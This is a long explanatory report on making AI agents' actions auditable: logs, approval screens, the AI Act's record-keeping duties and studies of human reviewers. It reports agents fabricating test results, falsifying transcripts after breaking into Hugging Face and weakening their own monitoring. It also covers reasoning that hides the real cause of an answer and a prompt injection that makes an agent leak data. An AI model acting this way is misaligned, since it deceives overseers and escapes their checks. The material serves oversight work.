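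The ledger needed both of its halves to catch false results. In one experiment, the researchers changed failed software tests to passes before the results reached either the model or the record, so the ledger's log of model traffic contained the same falsehoods. The other half of the ledger had logged the code that the test program returned when it finished, which exposed all 11 false results. A model that knew the comparison rules still got 35 of its 100 fabrications past the original check, although a one-line repair then caught all 50 in the second round. The experiments covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. Even so, the gap between 64 of 66 and 49% is large enough for a company to decide where to spend its effort.

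None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A company usually has other writers available, though. The invoice company could compare four accounts of the same payment:

| Account | Writer | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the clerk | The model | The words the clerk read | Anything the model left out or got wrong |
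| Assistant's log | The harness | Steps, retries and handoffs | Anything the harness drops |
| Tool gateway's log | A component between the assistant and its tools | Every call through the gateway, including the blocked first draft | Calls by another route, and the clerk's screen |
| Bank's log | The bank | The amount, account and time | The blocked draft, and whether the clerk or the assistant used the login |

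The bank's log is the hardest for anyone at the company to alter, but it begins only when a payment request arrives. The gateway's log covers more of the run, but the company has to be trusted not to alter it. Neither log is enough to confirm what was on the clerk's screen. A separate approval application should make the screen copy, because if the assistant's own software makes it, the clerk's defence depends on the system whose behaviour is in question.

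A gateway adds very little delay. In the Aegis tests, Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At ten calls per payment, the clerk would wait about a tenth of a second longer. False alarms are a bigger burden. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a company handling 200 payments a day, with ten calls each, would have to deal with about 24 false alarms daily. A gateway that only records calls would avoid these alarms but would also let the attacks through.

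### Three conditions for a claim about every action

A second record helps only if it is relevant to the question. Suppose the company tells its auditor that a clerk approves every payment. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a statement unless it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The company might instead say that every payment the assistant submitted in October had a clerk's prior approval under version 3 of the payment policy, according to the logs of the approval system and the bank.

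One unapproved payment is enough to contradict the claim that every payment met the policy, provided that the log of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every payment and that each one met the policy. Otherwise, the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true and should name the record that would have settled it. Zhao sets out three conditions that agents make harder to meet and proves that, under stated assumptions, no auditor can properly support such a claim unless those conditions hold.

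To check that a log is complete, an auditor needs a record of the same actions that the audited party does not write. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the assistant made two hundred payments, all with approval. In the second, it also made one payment without approval and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on the claim that every payment was approved. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". A complete log from the bank would show whether the extra payment was made.

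The second condition is authorisation, which requires an approval bound to the action's exact arguments rather than just a logged confirmation. In Zhao's constructed example, a law firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, and the approval must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash. A separate authorisation server issues the approvals. For one email, the server's log shows that a user approved that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway's log shows a matching delivery four seconds later. For another, the agent's log shows only that a user clicked a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The gateway delivered this email, but the server has no approval for it, so it violates the policy and contradicts the firm's claim, even though the user may well have meant to send it.

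The entry "A. Brandt approved" in the invoice record is a logged confirmation. The screen read "Supplier verified. Pay 18,400 euros?" and did not show the account number, so the click is consistent with a payment to either the supplier's old account or the fraudster's. A bound approval would name the invoice, the amount and the account ending 4471, and the payment system could refuse any request that differed from it. This would protect the company if the assistant changed the account after the click. It would not have stopped this fraud unless someone had questioned the account number, and Zhao states that even a bound approval does not show what the approver understood. The company should display everything an approval covers, so that the clerk does not formally approve an account number without seeing it.

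Approving every action separately can make people click from habit. Zhao addresses this by letting one approval cover a defined batch, such as several documents for one recipient. An auditor can still check whether each email fell within the batch.

The last condition is to test completeness separately from integrity. In Zhao's example, the signatures on the agent's log are valid and the log lists three emails, but the mail gateway's log shows four from the same account. The signatures do not show who sent the fourth, and the auditor cannot attribute it to the agent because a person may have used the account. The invoice company would face the same problem with the clerk's bank login, but could avoid it by giving the assistant a separate login.

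Zhao's short proofs use a simple model in which independent writers record accurately and the audited party may leave actions out but never invents any. Allowing invented actions would only add possible histories, so the conclusions about what an auditor cannot support would still hold. The conditions are not sufficient, since an action could bypass both the assistant's log and the gateway and leave no entry in either. Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment. For now, it is useful as a set of questions to ask a vendor, starting with who writes each log.

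### When logs are missing

In July 2026, AI agents from one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events but states that the company still did not know which model was behind the attack. The company had a long record of actions but could not say who was responsible for them.

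Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used, and it matched these with logs from its own platform. The timeline includes only the actions it could recover, and the total is unknown, so nobody can calculate the action coverage rate. OpenAI's evidence was fuller but also imperfect. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers whom OpenAI had invited in, notes that a small fraction of the activity was missing from its data and that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

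Repairs can remove evidence too. Before the attack, agents in OpenAI's tests had been exchanging messages through a server that stored software packages. OpenAI rebuilt that server in early July after an outage, and the rebuild erased the messages. A company that suspects an agent of misbehaving should copy the affected systems before repairing them, even if that delays the repair.

The surviving records were also too long to read by hand. Reading 17,600 actions at one a minute would take about 37 eight-hour working days. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the log, and wrote that this took hours instead of days. METR's team also delegated most of its reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Somebody therefore has to check an AI-written timeline against the original entries, at least for the actions on which the verdict depends.

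Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which can identify which agent wrote which part of a text without any logs. Each agent's choice of words carries a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can later use these patterns to identify the agent. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, although the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%.

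The company must build this method in before anything goes wrong, and the method only identifies who wrote a text, which is a small part of what an auditor needs. In the invoice case, it might show that the second agent wrote "supplier verified". It could not recover the account number that agent had read, establish whether a payment rule had run, or repair an altered log. An auditor also must not fill such gaps with guesses. If the company has lost its phone records for October, the lack of a recorded call doesn't prove that nobody called the supplier. Zhao recommends reporting the lost records as a failure of record-keeping and leaving the question of compliance undecided.

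### What the model's written reasoning can prove

Investigators value the written reasoning in a trace because a list of actions is often poor evidence of why an agent took them. Hugging Face worked mainly from actions and believed the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. METR researchers read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

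A model can write a plausible explanation that omits what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, so an investigator who relied on the text would usually have missed the reason for the answer.

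Those questions were easy enough for a model to use the hint without writing about it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions when a task was too hard without written steps. The reasoning behind a long investigation of a supplier may therefore be more informative than the few lines before a routine payment. But this advantage shrinks as models learn to do more without writing it down. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models in how well written reasoning can be monitored.

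A log of model traffic kept outside the harness can prove what the model wrote before it acted. If the text mentions the new account number, the investigator knows that the number had reached the model and can ask why the screen did not show it. The number's absence from the text reveals little, because it may have influenced the model anyway. If the assistant wrote that it had checked the account with the bank, only a tool call or the bank's log can confirm that it did.

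Readers easily lose track of whether an answer rests only on the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues asked three AI readers to quote the evidence for each answer and to label whether it included anything besides the agent's own words. The readers overstated the share of answers with such evidence by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. A record can make this mistake less likely by keeping the model's reasoning and tool results in separate fields and marking who or what wrote each.

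Even a complete record of an agent's reasoning may not show why it acted as it did. In both cases that OpenAI disclosed in October, the agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring on before they weakened it, yet OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for what they did. It plans to restart agents from the same point many times to see how often they make the same choice, to compare their behaviour in paired tests, and to examine the models' internal activity. The invoice company could run a smaller test by giving the assistant the same invoice repeatedly, sometimes with an account number two days old and sometimes with one four years old. If the recommendation never changed, the age of the account probably played no part in it, regardless of the written reasoning. To run that test, the company would need to have kept the exact inputs and still have access to the same version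 of the model.

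## What law and standards require, and how long to keep records

Keeping the exact inputs of every run would make later tests possible, but the law also affects what a company keeps. Some laws set a minimum period for keeping records, and data protection law limits what an employer may store about its staff. The EU's main rules on AI records are in the AI Act. Its logging duties do not apply yet, and they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

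Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes commentary by law firms, lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An assistant that prepares payments to suppliers fits none of these, so the invoice company probably has no logging duty under the Act. That could change if the company used AI to score its clerks on their approvals, which would probably fall under employment because that category includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

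### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after the sale and by the deployer during use. These requirements concern how the system behaves, and for most systems the article does not mention the reviewer.

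For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, the EU AI Act requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

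The minimum doesn't require logs to include images that produced no match. Leaving them out protects passers-by, but an investigator may later be unable to find out why the system missed someone. The minimum also doesn't require a record of what the two verifiers saw, so a log could meet it by listing two names beside a wrong match, without showing whether either person looked closely.

*Article 13* requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret logs. The provider only has to inform the organisation, so it could meet this duty with a technical manual that clerks and supervisors could not follow.

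Article 14 also requires providers to deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines how hard this last duty is to enforce, and finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the invoice case, an inspector could check that the provider's manual warned about over-reliance, but not whether the clerk still had the warning in mind at the 63rd approval. The provider also does not set the clerk's workload of two hundred payments a day.

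Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions with their own governance rules keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

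Six months gives a supplier plenty of time to notice missing money, but it is too short for an annual audit. A company that deleted logs after six months would lose the record of a January payment in July, before anyone audited that year's accounts. The words "under their control" also matter when a vendor hosts the assistant, because the vendor may hold the traces while the company holds the approval screens, and an investigator needs both. The contract should therefore set the same retention period for both.

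A retention policy is not enough either. Most mid-sized companies have one but often cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company can check this in an afternoon by asking an employee to find the log of one payment from five months ago.

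### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties without rewriting the articles on logging and oversight. The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys, they apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

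A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. A vendor could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without the logging that the Act requires of a rival tool launched in late December. AI agents may lose the exemption quickly because their makers often rebuild them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

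The Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19 for systems built into products, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not extend to Article 26, so deployers would still have to keep logs.

### Whether users must know that they are accountable

None of these articles requires the interface to show users that they may have to justify a decision. Article 26 comes fairly close, because it requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. But this duty covers workers who are "subject to" the system, such as employees whose shifts it allocates, and it is unclear whether that includes a clerk who works with the system. Even if it does, the employer would have to tell the clerk only that the system will be used, not that anyone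 reviews the clerk's decisions.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer. An employer that stores how long a named clerk spent on each approval is collecting personal data and must tell the clerk what the data is for and how long the employer will keep it. Secretly logging every approval would therefore usually be unlawful in the EU. But the employer can put the notice in a staff policy that the clerk reads once, and need not repeat it on the approval screen.

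| Rule | Having logs | Making them understandable | Showing users that they are accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Automatic recording | No | No, though biometric logs identify the verifiers |
| Article 13 | No | Instructions for the deployer | No |
| Article 14 | No | Output and limits of the system, not its logs | No, only awareness of over-reliance |
| Article 19 | Provider keeps them six months or more | No | No |
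| Article 26 | Deployer keeps them six months or more | No | Notice to workers about the system |
| GDPR | No, it limits them | Clear information about the data | Notice that the record exists, but not at the moment of decision |

A company that wants visible accountability in the sense used here has to design it voluntarily.

### The logging standards

The Act does not list the events that an ordinary high-risk system must log. Standards bodies are working out that detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the Act.

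The international draft standard for AI system logging is ISO/IEC 24970. Members voted on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, and the procedure ran in parallel at the European standards body CEN. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the standard at the next stage, as a final draft. The standard covers the capabilities a logging system needs and provides an information model, a common structure for describing events. It assumes that the organisation also has a risk management system.

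CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) connects that general text to the Act. Its first part, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, and CEN submitted the May 2026 draft to its members for comment. The draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12 and includes requirements for continually reassessing which events to log. It also covers storage, retention, log protection and privacy. Only the section on remote biometric identification has a heading for the people who review results, so the standard seems likely to omit other reviewers, as the Act does.

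The draft carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change. A buyer told that a product conforms to either text should ask which version the vendor means.

### What the guidance adds

Guidance is often more specific about users than law is. In the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to build audit interfaces where end users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. They cite an OpenAI proposal for an "action ledger", which users would check afterwards instead of approving each step. In the invoice case, the clerk could use a ledger to review the afternoon's payments and see the blocked first draft. The ledger would save the money only if it showed the changed account and the clerk opened it before the bank's 16:00 cut-off. Because it records the agent's conduct rather than the clerk's, a ledger is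 not a form of visible accountability.

The same report concludes that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Of these three properties, Article 12 clearly requires only automatic recording. It requires traceability only to a degree that suits the system's purpose, and it does not mention tampering.

In the United States, NIST has concentrated on identifying agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, quoted by Bengio and colleagues, argues that organisations must understand how identification, authentication and authorisation apply to agents in order to benefit from them. NIST's centre for AI standards also launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. This work helps with the "proposed by" line of a record, but it doesn't specify what the record should include about the person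 who approved the action. In its framework for agents, Singapore links agents to people by asking organisations to establish who is accountable for each agent.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, published examples of good and poor AI practice on 19 October 2026. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA proposes no new rules but expects human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and then had no clear way to challenge decisions when risks emerged. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) says the FCA's paper covers tools that staff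 use to support decisions, though its examples are only illustrative.

The FCA looks for accountability above the clerk's level. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them. The FCA followed this with guidance on AI agents in November. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if another company supplied the system. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs. A bank can hardly apply a policy on such payments if the assistant uses the clerk's login.

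The approval arrangement in the invoice example is common in finance. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* summarises a report for the FCA that sets out five levels of AI autonomy. At the fourth level, the AI prepares a transfer for a person to approve, and at the fifth, it carries out approved actions and logs them for people to review. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that gave full answers had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. These results may not apply to firms that did not take part.

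Legal 500 also reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. If a bank clerk noticed a forged account number and rejected the payment, that might be a near miss, but a log of only completed payments would not record it.

### When the record is about the clerk

The record of payment P-1187 shows that A. Brandt approved it in four seconds and had already approved 62 others that day. These entries are personal data, and Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that EU privacy law applies to personal data handled under the AI Act. The entries are still personal data if a code replaces the name, as long as the company can look up whose code it is. The supplier's emails may also contain personal data, such as the names and phone numbers of its staff.

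The AI Act lets countries and collective agreements give workers more protection than it does (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour, so a company there may have to negotiate with its works council before it turns on the fields about the reviewer.

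The details that help the company judge the clerk more fairly also make it easier to watch the clerk all day. A manager could use the approval times to rank clerks by speed, which might push clerks to approve even faster. Under the GDPR, the company must specify its purposes when it collects the data. It could limit them to investigating disputed payments, checking the payment rules and measuring the assistant's errors, and state in writing that the data will not be used for staff appraisal. Weekly statistics without names are enough to measure the errors.

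Access should follow those purposes. The clerk can see their own records, which they have a right to under the GDPR. The supervisor can see each day's payments and warnings but not how long anyone took. An investigator can open a payment's full record after entering a reason, and the system logs that access.

Masking the account number would bring back the undecidable rules described earlier. To avoid this, the company can run its account checks first, store the results, and then show most readers only the last four digits. To find two suppliers with the same account, it can store a keyed hash of the number, computed with a secret key. Someone who steals the log without the key cannot recover the number by testing guesses.

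No law prescribes the exact retention periods for this record as a whole. The following schedule would be a reasonable start for the invoice company:

| Part of the record | Why keep it | Who can open it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, approver and results of the rules | Accounts and audit | Finance staff and auditors | As long as accounting law requires |
| Copy of the screen, and what the assistant did not display | Disputed approvals | The clerk and investigators | 18 months |
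| Time on screen and number of approvals that day | Disputed approvals | The clerk and investigators | 6 months |
| Full trace, including emails and the model's reasoning | Causes of errors | Investigators | 6 months |

The 18-month period allows for an audit the following spring, about 15 months after a January payment. If the company deletes the times after six months, a clerk accused in the ninth month could no longer show how busy that day was. The clerk would still have the copy of the screen, which in this case is the better defence. When someone reports a problem, the company should suspend deletion of every related record. After the supplier's complaint of 15 October, it would keep both P-1187 and C-0932, the record of the changed account, until the case closed.

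Scheduled deletion can conflict with a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the links after it. Keeping content and names in separate stores, as described earlier, avoids this. The chain holds only hashes and codes, so it still passes verification after the company deletes a screen copy or a name. Each deletion needs its own entry with the date and the rule behind it, so that an investigator who finds a screen copy missing can tell routine deletion from a cover-up. Backups and the vendor's copies have to follow the same schedule, or data will remain after the deletion date the company gave its staff.

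## Making the record readable, and whether readers find the errors

A supervisor who wanted to stop payment P-1187 had until the bank's 16:00 cut-off to find it among the day's two hundred payments. Designers usually try to help such readers by layering the record. Readers start with a one-line statement of what the action does, can open a card with the evidence and assumptions behind it, and can then open the full trace if they doubt something on the card.

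### One entry in three layers

Suppose the company now logs every field, including the arguments and results that its old log dropped. When the assistant drafted the payment for the second time, the log gained this entry:

```
13:59:31 | purchasing-assistant 3.2 | session 5e07 | draft_payment
args: invoice 7731, payee "Hartmann Packaging", 18400.00 EUR, account ...4471
result: draft created | policy: order_number PASS, amount_limit PASS
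approval: pending
```

Every field in the entry is correct, and a clerk could read it twice without finding anything wrong. The clerk needs to know that the account number is two days old, but that fact is in a different entry, with the result of the second agent's query to the supplier file. The table shows the draft payment at each layer.

| Layer | What the reader sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
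| Statement of effect | Pays Hartmann Packaging 18,400 euros into an account that has been on file for two days | Why the account changed, which checks ran, and the blocked first draft |
| Card | **Requirements:** order number matches; amount within limit; phone call after change of bank details: no record found. **Assumptions:** the new account belongs to Hartmann Packaging; "supplier verified" means only that the company register lists the name. **Evidence:** supplier file, register entry, change request C-0932 | The order of the steps, the wording of the emailed request, and any assumption that the card's writer did not recognise as one |
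| Full trace | The log entry above, among hundreds of others | Nothing that the system logged, but the reader has to find the connections between entries |

The statement of effect has room for about one warning, so somebody has to decide in advance which facts it should cover. A template that used only the payee and the amount would have produced "Pays Hartmann Packaging 18,400 euros", which is true but would not have helped. The card has more room, but its most useful line, the one for assumptions, is also the hardest to write, because an assistant that believes the number in the supplier file is genuine is unlikely to list that as an assumption.

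*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes four principles for an approval screen. The screen should quote the user's original instruction word for word. It should take the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own record, because the agent's description may differ from what will run. It should state in one sentence the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. Finally, it should link each claim to the logged events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing. The screen therefore has to say "no record found" beside the phone call, because omitting the line would make it look as if there was nothing to check.

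### What readers miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent operates a web browser while the screen shows its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

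In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent or change its plan. The tasks were to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, list a cooking site's tuna appetisers in a spreadsheet, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the appetiser task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

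The one wrong cart is the clearest case of misplaced trust in a record. The participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries, and the log recorded three items as added. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two items. In the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price in six attempts and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

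Nine of the twelve complained that the text, plans and screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. The error counts measure the person and the agent together, so they do not show what share of errors a careful reader of the trace would catch.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

To measure reading by itself, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people finished tasks and asked whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of the twelve participants had taken part in the first study. The researchers made three displays by hand and left the full trace available beside them:

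- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explains the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that open the matching screenshot.
- The specification lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent completed, and then the assumptions the agent made.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

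| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgements, and its readers spent over two minutes longer on each task. They also went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display, so some of the advantage may come from the extra reading. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the specification's errors may have been easier to find.

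Participants' preferences are a poor guide to which display to build. On average they liked the full trace least but ranked it first for helping them check an answer. Opinions on the specification varied widely, and one person found its context "very torn apart".

In the last study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement took the reader to the step behind it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, and a red cross if the answer contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the plain trace, and half of the answers were wrong.

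The results use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the plain trace (g = -0.65). Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the plain trace (g = 0.85).

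The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants rejected with the plain trace but accepted with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one, so the new display did not help them find more errors.

Samples this small leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from -0.52 to 0.94, so the display might do moderate harm or a great deal of good. The interval for speed includes zero. The interval for false confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and rests on eleven missed errors per display, some of them missed by the same people. A study with twelve participants can show that a failure happens, and its interviews can suggest why, but it can't reliably rank displays or show how often readers miss errors in ordinary work. A researcher would need about 140 independent judgements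 per display for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% in the share of errors found.

### Why a plausible process reassures readers

In the comparison of the three displays, six of the twelve participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A reader who cannot repeat all the work can still ask whether the agent did what a competent person would have done, and participants found some errors this way. One participant noticed that the agent had never opened the individual reviews on which its answer depended. But this method mainly catches bad plans. If the plan is sound but the agent gets one step wrong, for instance by not scrolling to the end of a page, a summary of the steps looks the same as if everything had gone well.

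The invoice run would easily pass such a check, because it included a supplier check and a person's approval. The blocked first draft makes it look even more careful.

Visible evidence can reassure people in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". In the last study, nine of the twelve participants checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and some then missed an error elsewhere.

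Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined where this kind of checking fails. They first interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after the AI had succeeded several times. Some described approving commands and sending follow-up requests while checking only whether the final result worked. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until the AI made an obvious mistake, such as citing an article that did not exist.

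The researchers then had 36 programmers each work on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a silent defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they left in place, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

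In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the work beyond running the required tests. In 23 of these, the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, they tested something specific to the task. These tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. Of the other two fixes, one came from a generic check and one from reading the code.

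A good card leads the reader to checks whose results would change if the recommendation were wrong. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them from a member's charges. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. For the invoice, looking up Hartmann Packaging in the company register gives the same answer whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster. Comparing the account number with the one on last month's payment would distinguish the two.

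A visible failure may make people more alert to silent defects, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had the intervening task, so this result is suggestive at most. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

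An agent's choices can also narrow what a reader looks at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 people on shopping, social media and video websites, each containing one manipulative design. Each person did eight tasks alone and, for eight more tasks, watched a recording of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, which they could pause or skip if they disagreed with what it did. People overseeing the agent avoided a harmful preselected setting 80% of the time, compared with 33% when they worked alone, but they avoided an unnecessary registration only 25% of the time, compared with 40% alone.

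The paper reports that oversight improved results on 14 of the 16 designs, but its own percentages show an improvement on ten, no change on four and a decline on two. Only about eleven people encountered each design in each condition. In an earlier test without a human overseer, Operator also avoided eleven of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The gains may therefore come more from the agent than from the people watching it.

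The same people noticed less when overseeing the agent than when working alone, reporting that they saw no manipulation in 66% of cases compared with 59%. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and its live actions, often missing some of the actions. An approval card that shows only the option the assistant selected can also keep users from noticing alternatives. For a changed bank account, the card should show the old number next to the new one.

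### Displays that direct attention to the outcome

Hossain and colleagues tested their four principles on 80 volunteers, and one of their examples resembles the invoice case. In it, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request is wrong only because of what the agent copied into the file earlier.

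Each volunteer used one of four displays and made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The log and the consequence statement contained the same facts.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 (92%) | 16 seconds |
| Prompt with exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 (90%) | 23 seconds |
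| Original instruction and chronological log | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 (88%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a consequence statement | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 (86%) | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the consequence statement was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the statement may have made no difference. The result points the same way as the comparison between the specification and the flowchart. In both studies, people caught more problems when the display described the requirements the outcome had to meet or what the action would do than when it mainly retold the steps.

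The consequence statement did not help with violations that ran through several intermediate steps. Readers shown the log approved 7 of 30 such requests, as did readers shown the statement. The invoice fraud is even harder to catch, because a system that builds the statement from a single run would miss the earlier change of account.

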